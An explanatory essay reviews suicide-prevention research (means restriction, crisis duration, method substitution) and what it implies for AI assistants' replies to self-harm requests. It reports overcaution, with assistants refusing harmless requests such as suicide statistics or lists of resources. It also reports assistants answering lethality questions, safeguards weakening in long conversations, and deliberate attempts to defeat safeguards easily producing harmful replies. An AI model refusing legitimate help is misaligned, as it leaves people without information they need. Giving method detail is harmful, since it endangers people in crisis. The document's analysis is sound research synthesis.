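# What Suicide Prevention Evidence Implies for How AI Assistants Answer Self-Harm Requests

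## Method questions and the three ways an assistant can answer

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are programs that answer requests in ordinary language. Some people tell them about suicidal thoughts, and some ask how to harm or kill themselves. An assistant replies within seconds, usually based only on what the person has typed, so its developer has to decide in advance what a good reply looks like. Suicide researchers have spent decades studying related questions, such as whether restricting access to dangerous items saves lives, how news of a suicide affects readers, and what a crisis counsellor can achieve in one call.

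Anyone who is thinking about suicide or self-harm can talk to someone now by calling or texting 988 in the United States and Canada, or calling Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland. Find A Helpline, an online directory, lists services in other countries.

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) cites two more WHO figures: suicide is the third leading cause of death among people aged 15 to 29, and 73% of those who die by suicide live in low- and middle-income countries. Saltz and Leibowicz wrote the primer for a workshop held by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies, universities and civil society groups. It deals mainly with English-language conversations and American products, so it is least useful for the countries where most of the deaths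 occur.

Self-harm means deliberately injuring or poisoning oneself, whatever the intent. Non-suicidal self-injury is deliberate injury to one's own body without intent to die, though people who do it have a higher risk of attempting suicide later. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passive wish to be dead to an active plan. People move along that range in both directions, as Saltz and Leibowicz point out, sometimes within a single conversation, so a judgement about someone's risk can be out of date by the next message.

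A method question is a request for information about a way of harming or killing oneself. Method detail is information that would make an act of self-harm easier, more lethal or easier to hide. An assistant can sometimes answer a method question without giving method detail. For example, a mother who asks which things in the house she should lock away from her son is asking a method question, and an assistant can answer her without explaining how anyone might use them for self-harm.

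A developer has to decide whether the assistant should withhold method detail in response to such questions and, separately, whether it should keep talking with the person. An assistant can decline to answer the question and still continue the conversation, though the two decisions are easily confused.

### Refusal, redirection and engaged support

Suppose a man writes to an assistant late at night. He says he has lost his job and cannot face telling his family, and he asks about a way to end his life.

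In a refusal, the assistant declines the request and offers little or nothing else. It might reply, "I can't help with that." The man can type something different or close the window.

In redirection, the assistant points him to a crisis line, a professional or someone he trusts. It might reply, "I'm sorry you're in so much pain. I can't help with this, but a counsellor at 988 can talk with you right now, by phone or text." He then gets help only if he contacts one of them.

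In engaged support, the assistant withholds method detail but continues the conversation, asks about safety and helps him through the moment. It might reply, "I won't go into ways of doing that, but I'd like to keep talking. Are you thinking of killing yourself tonight?" He writes that he might be. The assistant asks whether he is alone, whether there is anything nearby he could put out of reach, and which friend or relative he could ring. It also gives him the crisis number and suggests he write down what he wants to say before he calls.

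The man gets no method detail in any of these exchanges. What separates them is whether anyone, or anything, goes on talking with him.

Real replies combine these elements. One reply that Saltz and Leibowicz reproduce from early 2026 has one sentence of refusal and one naming a suicide-prevention association. In another, ChatGPT answered a question about self-injury by first declining to describe ways of getting hurt. It then asked whether the person was safe, gave crisis numbers, described ways to get through the urge, suggested moving dangerous things out of reach and invited the person to say what had made the day so hard. The refusal, referral and engaged support in that reply do not interfere with one another.

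Santos and colleagues (2025), whose study Saltz and Leibowicz summarise, broke replies down in a similar way. Four licensed mental health professionals defined five things that a safe reply to a person in crisis should do: acknowledge the risk openly, express concern, encourage the person to seek help, name a specific resource, and invite the person to keep talking. The six leading models tested did many of these things, but few consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open. Judd and colleagues (2025) applied the same five criteria to OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model, and found that it became less likely to invite further conversation as the user showed more signs of suicide risk.

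Assistants have also made mistakes on the other decision, both by withholding harmless information and by giving out dangerous information. McBain and colleagues (2025), in a RAND study that the primer also covers, found that Gemini would not give a direct answer even when asked how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. ChatGPT declined to list good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, yet both it and Claude answered some questions about lethality directly.

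The best response is still disputed. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation may abandon a user in crisis, which can itself be harmful. But long conversations also carry risks. OpenAI has found that its safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, and families have sued developers, alleging that chatbots contributed to suicides. Common Sense Media, an American child-safety group, warned in 2025 that a warm tone can delay a teenager from reaching a human being. The disagreement is about what happens to people after each kind of reply, so resolving it depends more on evidence than on principle.

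### What developers tell their models to do

In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, OpenAI (2025) told its models that they "must not encourage or enable self-harm". The rule is at "root" level, so neither a business building on the model nor a user can override it. The model should also convey that the user is not alone and that people and resources can help, and it should always advise seeking immediate help if the danger is imminent. It should take the same approach when the context strongly suggests a credible risk to someone's life, even if the person has not mentioned suicide. On paper, OpenAI therefore forbids method detail outright and asks for both redirection and support.

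OpenAI has revised the document several times since. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an update in December 2025 added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which say the model should refuse role-play about self-harm, refuse to help hide harm, and encourage involving parents or other trusted adults. An update in August 2026 clarified how the model should relate to teenagers. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger revision, organised around five values. The release note, reprinted in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, lists changes to memory, personalisation, oversight and some default behaviours, but none to the rule on self-harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, with the absolute prohibitions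 and the order of authority essentially unchanged.

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT more visibly than it has changed its rule for self-harm requests. In 2025, OpenAI said it referred people who expressed intent to harm themselves to real-world resources and was still exploring ways to connect them with trusted contacts or licensed therapists. By May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) listed connecting people with someone they trust among the things ChatGPT does when needed. It also announced updates to catch risk that emerges gradually, which a filter that reads one message at a time will tend to miss.

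Anthropic's main document is a constitution for Claude. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI writes rules of action, while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue. The constitution does contain some fixed protections for users. The January 2026 version requires Claude to point people to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever the business deploying it has instructed. Saltz and Leibowicz report that, as of February 2026, a classifier, which is a separate program, also looks for signs of suicide or self-harm in the conversation and displays a banner with crisis resources. The banner lets Anthropic redirect the person without ending Claude's part of the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz also note Anthropic's efforts to stop Claude from agreeing with a user's hopeless thoughts.

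Google had the most restrictive policy of the three in early 2026. According to Saltz and Leibowicz's summary, when Google's systems rate a message as very likely to concern suicide or self-harm, Gemini shows crisis resources and does not continue the conversation, which is almost pure redirection. But the primer's samples from the same month include a long Gemini reply to a question about self-injury, with coping techniques as well as places to call, so either the policy did not cover that question or Gemini did not follow it. Among the other developers, Meta supplied optional filters to businesses using its models, xAI banned uses that promote harm to human life, and DeepSeek had no public policy on self-harm.

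Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to the police or connected the person directly with a human helper. OpenAI said it did not refer these cases to the police because the conversations are private. So even the most supportive of these assistants could at that point give someone a phone number but could not make a warm handoff, in which one helper connects the person directly to the next.

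### A ladder of evidence

A published rule is a statement of what a company wants. Finding out what a reply does to the person who reads it takes measurement, and researchers measure five rather different things. They run here from the most telling to the least:

1. Deaths and attempts. Researchers count suicides or suicide attempts among people who did and did not receive some form of help, or in a population before and after a change.
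2. Callers' distress. A crisis service or a researcher asks people how suicidal or how upset they feel at the start of a contact, and asks again at the end or some weeks later.
3. Uptake of help. Researchers record whether the person went on to call the number, keep the appointment or use the safety plan (a short written plan of warning signs, coping steps and contacts).
4. Clinicians' ratings of replies. Professionals read what an assistant wrote, often to an invented user, and judge how good it was.
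5. Automated ratings. Software, often another AI model, scores the replies against a written standard.

Evidence from the top of the list is scarce because suicide is rare even among people at high risk, so trials that measure deaths must be very large. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Suppose a better kind of reply cut that figure from three in a hundred to two, which would be a remarkable success. To detect the difference by the usual standards (5% significance and 80% power), a trial would need to follow about 3,800 high-risk people in each group for two years. Among ordinary users, whose risk is far lower, it would need many times more. Attempts are more common than deaths, so trials that measure them can be smaller,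 but researchers still have to contact participants again later and ask about them.

Distress and uptake are easier to measure, and both concern real people. Anand and Desai (2023) compared warm handoffs with electronic referrals in a children's clinic and found that families who received warm handoffs were significantly more likely to engage with mental health services. This suggests that the way a helper makes a referral can change what people do next, though it doesn't show whether any deaths were prevented.

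Clinicians' ratings measure an expert's opinion of a reply, not its effect on a person. Platformer reported that OpenAI's panel of physicians and psychologists disagreed up to 29% of the time about whether particular replies were desirable. Automated ratings are quick enough to run on every new model, but they measure only how well replies match the developer's own standard. According to The Decoder, the share of suicide-related replies that met OpenAI's standard in its own tests rose from 77% to 91% with an update to GPT-5 in October 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that substandard replies across its sensitive topics fell by 65 to 80% after work with more than 170 mental health experts. These gains are real progress only if the standard is sound, because a model that got better at meeting a bad standard would show the same improvement in its scores.

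The order is not a strict ranking of studies, because a careful randomised trial of whether people call a crisis line can be more informative than a loose before-and-after comparison of deaths. But a claim that one kind of reply saves lives needs evidence from near the top of the list, or at least a well-tested link from the lower measures to the higher ones.

Nearly all the direct evidence on AI assistants comes from the bottom of the evidence hierarchy. Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, searched six databases for studies from January 2020 to December 2025 in which someone discussed suicide or self-harm with a chatbot. They screened 1,042 records, read 126 papers in full and kept 29. Twenty of the 29 were only audits, in which researchers sent a chatbot a message disclosing suicide risk and judged the response. Two developed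 chatbots or ways of evaluating them, one tested whether users could get around the safeguards, and six combined approaches. Kelly and colleagues call for studies that follow people in real-world or clinical settings and measure short- and long-term outcomes.

The audits are still useful for judging the replies themselves. Kelly and colleagues found that chatbots generally did well on empathy and validation and rarely gave overtly harmful replies under ordinary conditions. Deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards, however, easily produced bad replies. Leading commercial models did better than open-source models and many companion apps. The replies were often generic. Chatbots did not ask about risk unprompted, often took several messages to mention a crisis line or a professional, and did worst when the risk was moderate or the person expressed it ambiguously.

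Such results go out of date quickly. By March 2026 OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o, the original GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, so most of the ChatGPT models that researchers could test during 2025 are no longer the ones people use. Most newer outside checks have also been audits. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens in October 2026, found failures in five areas, and rated the product as a whole an unacceptable risk.

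No chatbot in any of the 29 papers recommended, unprompted, limiting access to lethal means, which is a standard part of a clinician's safety plan. The ChatGPT reply of February 2026 that suggested moving dangerous things out of reach may mean that developers have begun to address this omission, but it is only one reply to one question.

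## How restricting access to means changes deaths

Clinicians advise people at risk to put dangerous things out of reach because of decades of research on means restriction, the practice of making a method of suicide harder to reach or less lethal. Families can do this at home, sometimes with the help of lethal-means counselling, and governments can do it for a whole population by changing what shops may sell or putting a fence along a bridge. Most of the evidence comes from government measures, because death records can show the effect of a change that reaches millions of people but not one made in a single household.

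An AI developer who withholds details about methods also puts an obstacle in someone's way, and this research is the best evidence that obstacles can save lives. But the research is about physical obstacles, and it would take separate evidence to show whether knowing about a method counts as having access to it.

Sarchiapone, Mandelli and colleagues (2011) explain in *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* how restricting access could prevent deaths. An obstacle may delay an attempt until the crisis has passed. If the person turns to another method (method substitution), it may be one that more people survive. This reasoning assumes that crises are often short, that people are slow to change their plans, and that methods differ in case fatality, the share of attempts by a given method that end in death. It also assumes that most people who survive go on living, because otherwise the obstacle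 would only postpone their deaths.

### Why a delay can save a life

The best-known figure on the length of a suicidal crisis comes from *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009), for which Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues interviewed 82 hospital patients in Innsbruck, Austria, within three days of a suicide attempt. Thirty-nine of them (47.6%) said that ten minutes or less had passed between their first persistent thought of suicide in that crisis and the attempt, and 74% acted within ten minutes of deciding to. A smaller group had been thinking about suicide for at least a day.

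Other studies of the same question have had broadly similar results. In *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues found a median of 30 minutes among patients in India, with the middle half of answers between 5 minutes and 2 hours. In a study of young women in China that Deisenhammer and colleagues cite, 40% had considered self-harm for ten minutes or less.

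All of these figures rely on the memories of survivors, who may want an attempt to look more or less deliberate than it was. The figures also leave out people who died. Long, determined crises may be more common in that group, because the Innsbruck patients whose crises lasted longer scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent.

A ten-minute crisis may be the end of a much longer process, and it may have involved some planning. Two thirds of the Innsbruck patients had attempted suicide before, and the study timed only their latest episode. *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* followed up yes-or-no survey questions with more detailed ones. Among people who had thought about suicide but denied ever making a plan, 65% had thought of a method and 29% had made some kind of preparation.

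Studies that question people in real time don't have to rely on memory. *A Systematic Review of Ecological Momentary Assessment Procedures of Self-Harm* covers one in which researchers sent questions to ten adolescents' phones nine times a day for two weeks. Their desire to die rose and fell significantly over hours as well as days and weeks. The study was very small and didn't record when any attempts happened, but it supports the idea that the danger comes in peaks.

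The Innsbruck interviews are also relevant to whether a helper should keep talking, because they show that there is often a chance for conversation during a crisis of this kind. Most patients were alone when they began thinking about suicide, but 63 of the 82 had some contact with another person before the attempt, usually by telephone, and 16 of them told that person they wanted to die. The study can't show how often a conversation is enough to prevent an attempt, because it included only people who went on to make one.

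There is less evidence that people settle on one method. In *Stability in the choice of method*, Deisenhammer, Kuen and colleagues interviewed 130 people soon after an attempt. They found that 63.1% had considered only one method throughout the crisis. This was more common when the crisis lasted an hour or less, which is when an obstacle should help most. But 26.9% had used a different method from the one they first had in mind, and over half of those who had made several attempts had used more than one method over the years. The interviews provide little direct evidence about people who meet an obstacle, because the researchers asked what patients had considered, not what they would have done if their first choice had been unavailable.

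Comparisons between places also provide evidence that availability matters. Sarchiapone and colleagues describe a study of New York City's five counties, which had similar suicide rates for methods that were equally accessible in all five. The differences in their overall rates came entirely from methods that were easier to access in some counties than in others. If people simply switched to whatever method was available, the overall rates should have been much more alike.

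Outcomes for people who survive self-harm are better documented. *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm* (Owens, Horrocks and House, 2002) reviewed 90 studies that followed people after hospital treatment for self-harm. In the typical study, about 2% had died by suicide within a year, and in studies lasting more than nine years, about 7% had. Most survivors therefore did not die by suicide during follow-up, although their risk in the first year was still hundreds of times that of the general population. *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition* (Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell, 2014) later reviewed 177 papers and estimated that 1.6% died by suicide within a year. The rate is lower for young people. In the cohort from *Risk of subsequent self-harm, suicide attempts and suicide*, 0.26% died by suicide in the year after their first hospital-treated self-harm,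 and the risk was highest in the first month.

Owens and colleagues rated the quality of studies on a ten-point scale, and those of suicide within a year had a median score of only 2.5. Some researchers had looked for deaths only in local coroners' records, which miss anyone who has moved away. The median suicide rate within a year was 0.5% in British studies and almost five times higher elsewhere, and Owens and colleagues could not explain the difference.

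Selection is a deeper problem, because many of these emergency department patients never meant to die. The people a restriction saves would otherwise have died, and they may be at greater risk afterwards than these patients are on average.

Richard Seiden's 1978 follow-up study, *Where Are They Now?*, comes closer to the right group because it followed people who had gone to an American bridge to end their lives and been stopped by someone else. Of the 515 people Seiden traced, all stopped between 1937 and 1971, about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. They may have been more ambivalent than those who died there, since someone who can be stopped has usually hesitated long enough for a passer-by or an officer to notice. The finding makes it hard to believe that a thwarted attempt merely postpones a death in most cases, but it doesn't give a reliable percentage for everyone.

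### The arithmetic of deaths

The parts of the argument fit into one formula:

deaths = attempts × the sum, over all methods, of (share of attempts × case fatality)

A restriction can lower the number of attempts, change the share of attempts that involve each method, or reduce the case fatality of a method that people continue to use. In a hypothetical population, 1,000 people attempt suicide in a year. Two hundred use method A, which has a case fatality of 60%, and 800 use method B, which has a case fatality of 5%. Method A causes 120 deaths and method B causes 40, for a total of 160.

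Suppose a government removes method A completely. If half its users switch to B and the other half make no attempt, 900 people use B and 45 die. If all of them switch, 1,000 people use B and 50 die. Even in this second case, where everyone still makes an attempt, deaths fall by more than two thirds, so evidence that people switch methods does not prove that a restriction has failed.

The same formula can give the opposite result. If the government removes method B and half of its 800 users switch to A, 600 people use A and 360 die.

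| Situation | Attempts by A | Attempts by B | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods available | 200 | 800 | 160 |
| A removed, half its users switch | 0 | 900 | 45 |
| A removed, all its users switch | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| B removed, half its users switch | 600 | 0 | 360 |

Removing a method lowers deaths only if the proportion of its users who switch, multiplied by the case fatality of the method they switch to, is smaller than the case fatality of the method removed. Method B has a case fatality of 5% and method A 60%, so removing B increases deaths if more than one in twelve of its users (5% divided by 60%) switch to A. Removing A lowers deaths even if all of its users switch to B.

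*Analysis of the Cost Effectiveness of a Suicide Barrier*, a study of a planned bridge barrier, based its estimate on the cautious assumption that everyone the barrier stopped would attempt suicide another way.

*Declines in the Lethality of Suicide Attempts Explain the Decline in Suicide* reports that Australia recorded 16,797 non-fatal attempts and 2,287 deaths in 1994, and 32,304 non-fatal attempts and 1,787 deaths in 2007. The share of all attempts, across every method, that ended in death fell from 12.0% to 5.2%. Had it stayed at 12.0%, about 4,100 people would have died in 2007. Some of this fall may be an artefact, because if hospitals got better at recording minor cases, attempts would appear to rise and case fatality to fall. But better recording of survivors cannot explain the drop in the number of deaths.

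### What happened when access changed

Researchers can't randomly assign half a country to live with a dangerous product, so the evidence on deaths comes from natural experiments, in which they compare deaths before and after a change to a law, product or structure. Often the change had nothing to do with suicide, which makes it less likely that a rise or fall in suicides prompted it. But a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the change from the effects of other things that happened over the same years.

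The classic case is British domestic gas, which suppliers gradually replaced from 1958 with a less toxic kind. In *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021) reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries on this and other restrictions. In England and Wales, suicides by domestic gas fell by about 85% between 1962–63 and 1970–71, and the overall suicide rate fell by a third. In a standard comparison of the year before the change with ten years after it, Lim and colleagues found that suicides by other methods rose by 28%, much too little to offset the fall in gas suicides.

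Elsewhere, the same change was followed by a smaller fall in the overall suicide rate, or by a rise. In Scotland, suicides by domestic gas fell by 95%, but suicides by other methods rose by 57% and the overall rate fell by only 10%. In the Netherlands, gas suicides nearly disappeared, but the overall rate rose by 31%. Overall rates also rose in Belgium, Japan and Australia.

Substitution of other methods for gas doesn't explain the Dutch numbers well. Between 1962 and 1973, gas suicides fell by 13.6 per million people, while suicides by all other methods rose by 34.2 per million, two and a half times as much. People who would otherwise have died by gas can hardly account for most of that increase. Something else was probably raising the Dutch suicide rate, and would have done so even without the new gas. Factors other than the gas supply may also have contributed to the fall in English suicides.

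Lim and colleagues compared 29 restrictions on poisons to test whether people switch to other methods. If people simply switched, the biggest falls in suicide by the restricted poison should accompany the biggest rises in suicide by other methods, and a line through the points would have a slope of −1. The slope was −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.14, and they concluded that changes in other methods were coincidental. The test is weaker than it looks because they put the change in other methods on the horizontal axis. Those changes were large and had many causes, so they would flatten the line even if a good deal of switching had taken place. A safer reading is that suicides by other methods rose and fell for many reasons, with no consistent pattern of full substitution.

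The most striking results come from Sri Lanka, which had one of the highest suicide rates in the world in the mid-1990s. Pesticides were a common means of self-poisoning in its farming areas. The government banned the most toxic products in stages from 1984, completing the ban on the most dangerous class in 1995 and adding further bans between 2008 and 2011. In *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, Knipe, Metcalfe and colleagues (2014) used police records covering nearly the whole island and found that deaths from self-poisoning fell from 42 per 100,000 people in 1994–96 to 11 in 2010–12. Deaths by the main alternative method rose from 3 per 100,000 in the mid-1970s to 8 in 2010–12, so some people may have switched methods, but this rise was much smaller than the fall in self-poisoning.

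Hospital data suggest how this happened. Between 2004 and 2010, the rate of hospital admissions for poisoning rose by 41% among men and 56% among women, while the share of pesticide-poisoning patients who died in hospital roughly halved. Sri Lankans were still poisoning themselves, but more of them survived because the available products were less toxic. This could happen without anyone switching to a different method.

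Knipe and colleagues also found that a model based on calendar years fitted the changes better than one based on generations, as expected if something in the environment changed for everyone at about the same time. An earlier study by the same research group found that none of unemployment, alcohol misuse, divorce or the civil war tracked the decline. The bans may not explain the decline among young people, whose rates began falling in the early 1980s, around or before the first ban. But suicides fell again after Sri Lanka banned more products in 2008–2011, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation. Lim and colleagues report that between 2011 and 2015 pesticide suicides halved, the overall suicide rate fell by about a fifth, and suicides by other methods stayed level.

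The UK took a milder measure in 1998, when it required shops and pharmacies to sell certain common medicines in smaller packs. People can still visit several shops, so the rule adds some delay and inconvenience. According to Lim and colleagues, suicides involving the main medicine covered fell from 149 in 1997 to 69 in 2009 in England and Wales, while suicides by other methods hardly changed.

Researchers have argued over how much of that fall the rule explains. Sarchiapone and colleagues cite one group that noticed deaths from several other medicines falling at the same time, and another that concluded the limits had not reduced deaths at all. Later work used interrupted time series analysis, which projects the earlier trend forward and measures how far the real figures depart from it. Only four of the 62 studies in Lim and colleagues' review did this, and all four concerned medicines in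 England and Wales. They provide stronger evidence for pack limits than the simple comparisons behind the more dramatic results on gas provide for those results.

In 2006 the Israeli army told soldiers to leave their weapons on base when they went home for the weekend. Gad Lubin and colleagues (2010) reported that the army's suicide rate then fell by 40%. Most of the fall came from suicides with firearms at weekends, and the weekday rate didn't change significantly. That pattern makes this small study unusually persuasive, because a better mental health service or a calmer year should have lowered deaths on weekdays too. There was also no noticeable shift from weekend suicides to suicides on base during the week. However, the numbers of deaths were small, and young conscripts under orders are not much like the general public.

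Studies of bridge barriers come closest to testing the effect of a single obstacle at a single place. BMJ Group's *Findings highlight the importance of barriers to prevent suicides by jumping* describes a recent case at a large American bridge, where deaths averaged 2.48 a month from 2000 to mid-2018. Engineers finished installing safety nets in January 2024, and deaths averaged 0.67 a month over the rest of that year, a fall of 73%. One year is a short time, and staff and volunteers were also intervening more often than before the work began (11 times a month, up from about 8), so the nets may not explain the whole fall. The researchers could not check whether people went elsewhere.

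The evidence from an Australian bridge described in *Effectiveness of surveillance technology for the prevention of suicides in public spaces* has a similar problem. Deaths there dropped close to zero after the authorities put up a barrier in 2015, but they had begun to fall in 2012, when cameras and crisis telephones were installed. Sarchiapone and colleagues report that when a city in Australasia removed the barriers from a central bridge in 1996, after 60 years, suicides at the site rose immediately and substantially. General improvements in mental health care can't explain that rise, although they might explain a fall after a barrier is installed.

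Some people do go to other sites. A pooled analysis by Jane Pirkis and colleagues, which Lim and colleagues cite, found that barriers cut deaths by 86% at the protected sites, while deaths at nearby sites rose by 44%. Overall, deaths of this kind fell by 28%, which is still a large benefit but only about a third of the percentage drop at the protected sites.

### The 2025 overview of reviews

*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 earlier reviews, which covered 179 separate studies from 32 countries. It rated 12 of the 20 as "critically low" in quality. That rating sounds harsher than it is. A review received it for failing on two critical points, commonly not registering a protocol in advance and not listing every excluded study, and some of these reviews are older than the main protocol registry. Still, nearly all the underlying studies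 were observational, a limitation that careful reviewing can't remove.

The evidence for barriers looked strongest. In the one high-quality review that pooled results, deaths at protected sites fell by 91%. But the ten reviews on the subject drew on only 22 studies between them, so their agreement largely reflects the same few bridges and stations counted repeatedly. It remains unclear whether deaths moved to other sites. A pooled analysis of seven studies found no statistically significant increase at those sites, but its best estimate was a 46% rise, with a confidence interval running from a 16% fall to a rise of more than 150%.

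In the better recent studies of pesticide bans, pesticide suicides fell by 28% to 61% and total suicides, the most important measure, fell by 7% to 45%. Bans worked better than requiring buyers to have licences. Among five studies of rules that made pesticides harder to get without banning them, only one was large enough to be informative, and it found no reduction in self-poisoning. Even bans had exceptions, as use of another method increased in India and suicides by other methods rose over the longer term in Taiwan.

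Five of six British studies of restrictions on medicine packs found that hospital admissions for self-poisoning fell by 11% to 31% after 1998. Results for deaths were mixed at first but more favourable in later studies. Safer domestic gas reduced gas suicides in all 13 countries where Lim and colleagues could calculate a change. Suicides by other methods then rose in eight of those countries, making domestic gas the overview's clearest case of possible substitution.

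Restrictions on firearms had the weakest support of the main measures. Recent reviews suggest that they may reduce suicides, but the effects are small and the studies have serious limitations. In a review of suicide among young people, five of six studies found fewer firearm suicides after a restriction, but the overall suicide rate did not fall, perhaps because firearms already accounted for few of the deaths in those countries. A small effect in such studies does not show that a policy fails. Purtle, Mauri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* that studies of a single policy, like trials, often have too few deaths to detect a real benefit.

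There is almost no evidence on some questions. Steeg and colleagues found no completed studies on preventing suicide on roads and little on residential buildings. Only one study of barriers gave separate results for men and women, and it found a reduction only among men. Apart from the work on pesticides, nearly all the research comes from high-income countries, although most suicides happen elsewhere.

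## Whether information about a method works like access to it

A fence along a bridge stops people regardless of what they know. An AI assistant that withholds details about a method changes only what the person knows, so the case for withholding them depends on how that knowledge affects what the person does.

### From a question to a death

An answer causes a death only if the person learns something from it that they would not have found elsewhere, and this changes which method they choose. They would then have to get hold of whatever the method needs, make an attempt, and die when they would otherwise have survived.

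The table follows 10,000 imaginary people who ask a method question and get a full answer. The shares are invented, because nobody has measured them among users of AI assistants. The last column lists the real evidence on each link.

| Link | Invented share | People left | Evidence on the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question to new knowledge | 10% | 1,000 | Audits of search results and chatbot replies |
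| Knowledge to choice of method | 20% | 200 | Interviews, and deaths after publicity |
| Choice to acquisition | 50% | 100 | Interviews and coroners' reports |
| Acquisition to attempt | 10% | 10 | Mostly inference, as far as information is concerned |
| Attempt to a death that would not otherwise have happened | 20% | 2 | Strong, from means restriction |

The shares are multiplied together, so halving any of them halves the expected number of deaths. If only 1% of askers would not have found the same facts elsewhere, instead of 10%, the expected number falls from 2 to 0.2. The calculation leaves out people deterred by the information and people who attempt suicide only because they learned of a method.

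The last link in the chain, from access to a method to death, is the best established, as the pesticide bans in Sri Lanka showed. Knowledge of a method would have to affect deaths through the earlier links, which are less well established.

### Cognitive availability

Florentine and Crane (2010), in *Suicide prevention by limiting access to methods*, distinguish physical access to a method from its cognitive availability, meaning how readily it comes to mind as an option. They argue that the media can increase cognitive availability by publishing technical information, by sensationalising a method, or by portraying it inaccurately in a way that makes it attractive.

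The concept helps explain why people in different places use different methods even when the same things are on sale. *The leading methods of suicide in Taiwan, 2002-2008* repeats one of Florentine and Crane's examples, a method that had become common in parts of East Asia but caused very few deaths in Western countries, where people could also buy what it required. But the paper puts more weight on socio-cultural acceptability, the influence of a culture's norms, traditions and moral attitudes on the choice of method. These can make a method unthinkable even to someone who knows all about it.

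Cognitive availability includes at least having heard of a method, knowing how to carry it out, and seeing it as something a person like oneself might do. News reports mainly affect whether people have heard of a method and whether they can see someone like themselves using it. An assistant that answers a question about a particular method mostly supplies knowledge of how to carry it out, since the person asking has already heard of it. Evidence about news coverage therefore applies only partly to assistants.

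When people explain their choice of method, they mention access more often than information. Marzano, Katsampa and colleagues (2021), in *Patterns and motivations for method choices in suicidal thoughts and behaviour*, surveyed 1,398 people in the UK who had thought about suicide, 712 of whom had attempted it. Most had considered more than one method. When explaining which methods they had thought about, 23% mentioned accessibility. Among those who had made an attempt, 44% mentioned it when explaining the method they had used, making it the most common reason. About 10% said they had used a method after being exposed to it through family, friends or the media.

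That is some evidence against treating information as equivalent to access, but it is limited because the respondents were volunteers who had survived, and people may not remember where an idea came from. Information and access are also hard to separate, because an object that was always in the house may only become a means of suicide once a person learns it could be used that way.

Knowing about a method can also put people off it. *Understanding the influence of suicide bereavement on the cognitive availability of suicide* describes interviews with 20 British adults who had lost someone to suicide. Everyone who discussed methods felt deterred from the one the dead person had used, because they feared pain or wanted to spare others. But they had learned about the method through a devastating loss, which written instructions do not convey. Being put off one method is also different from being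 put off suicide, which some participants had come to see as more acceptable.

### Deaths after a book of instructions

In 1991, a society that advocated voluntary euthanasia published a best-selling book recommending particular suicide methods to people with terminal illnesses. The closest thing to a direct test of the effect of instructions is a study by Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1993), which examined suicides in New York City in the year after publication. Deaths by a recommended method rose substantially, but deaths by other methods and the overall suicide rate showed no statistically significant change.

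A national follow-up in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* (1994) compared US suicides in 1991 with those in 1990. Deaths by one method the book recommended rose by 30.8%, from 334 to 437, and deaths by another rose by 5.4%, from 3,143 to 3,314. The total number of suicides did not change. The first rise is hard to attribute to chance, but the second is closer to normal year-to-year variation. Neither study had a comparison group of people the book could not have reached.

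The studies are fairly good evidence that instructions affect the choice of method, but the numbers are too small to show whether the book caused additional deaths or only changed how people died. The two increases add up to 274 deaths, in a country where about 30,000 people died by suicide each year. If all 274 were additional deaths, the national total would have risen by less than 1%. If all 274 people would otherwise have died by some other method, the fall in deaths by other methods would have been just as hard to detect.

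### How new methods spread

Some methods have gone from rare to common within a few years. Paul, Mergl and Hegerl (2017), in *Has information on suicide methods provided via the Internet negatively impacted suicide rates?*, summarise studies from Hong Kong and Japan in which one method grew from about 1% of suicides to 25% or 30% within a decade. In one study they cite, 87% of people who survived an attempt by that method said the media had influenced their choice. Deaths by another method increased 17-fold in England and Wales between 2001 and 2011. Physical access alone does not easily explain changes this fast, or the rises in particular methods after the deaths of celebrities.

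In Germany, deaths from one group of suicide methods rose from 184 in 2007 to 537 in 2015, and Paul and colleagues looked for a link with internet use. Google searches for a related phrase also rose, but the correlations rest on nine yearly figures, and almost any two things that grew over that period will correlate. Searches for "depression" correlated with the deaths about as well, and searches for suicide methods in general tended to fall as the deaths rose. Paul and colleagues draw no causal conclusion.

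The German evidence on substitution is also mixed. Men accounted for 278 of the 353 additional deaths by these methods, yet the overall suicide rate among men did not rise significantly. Among women it rose by 1.7% a year.

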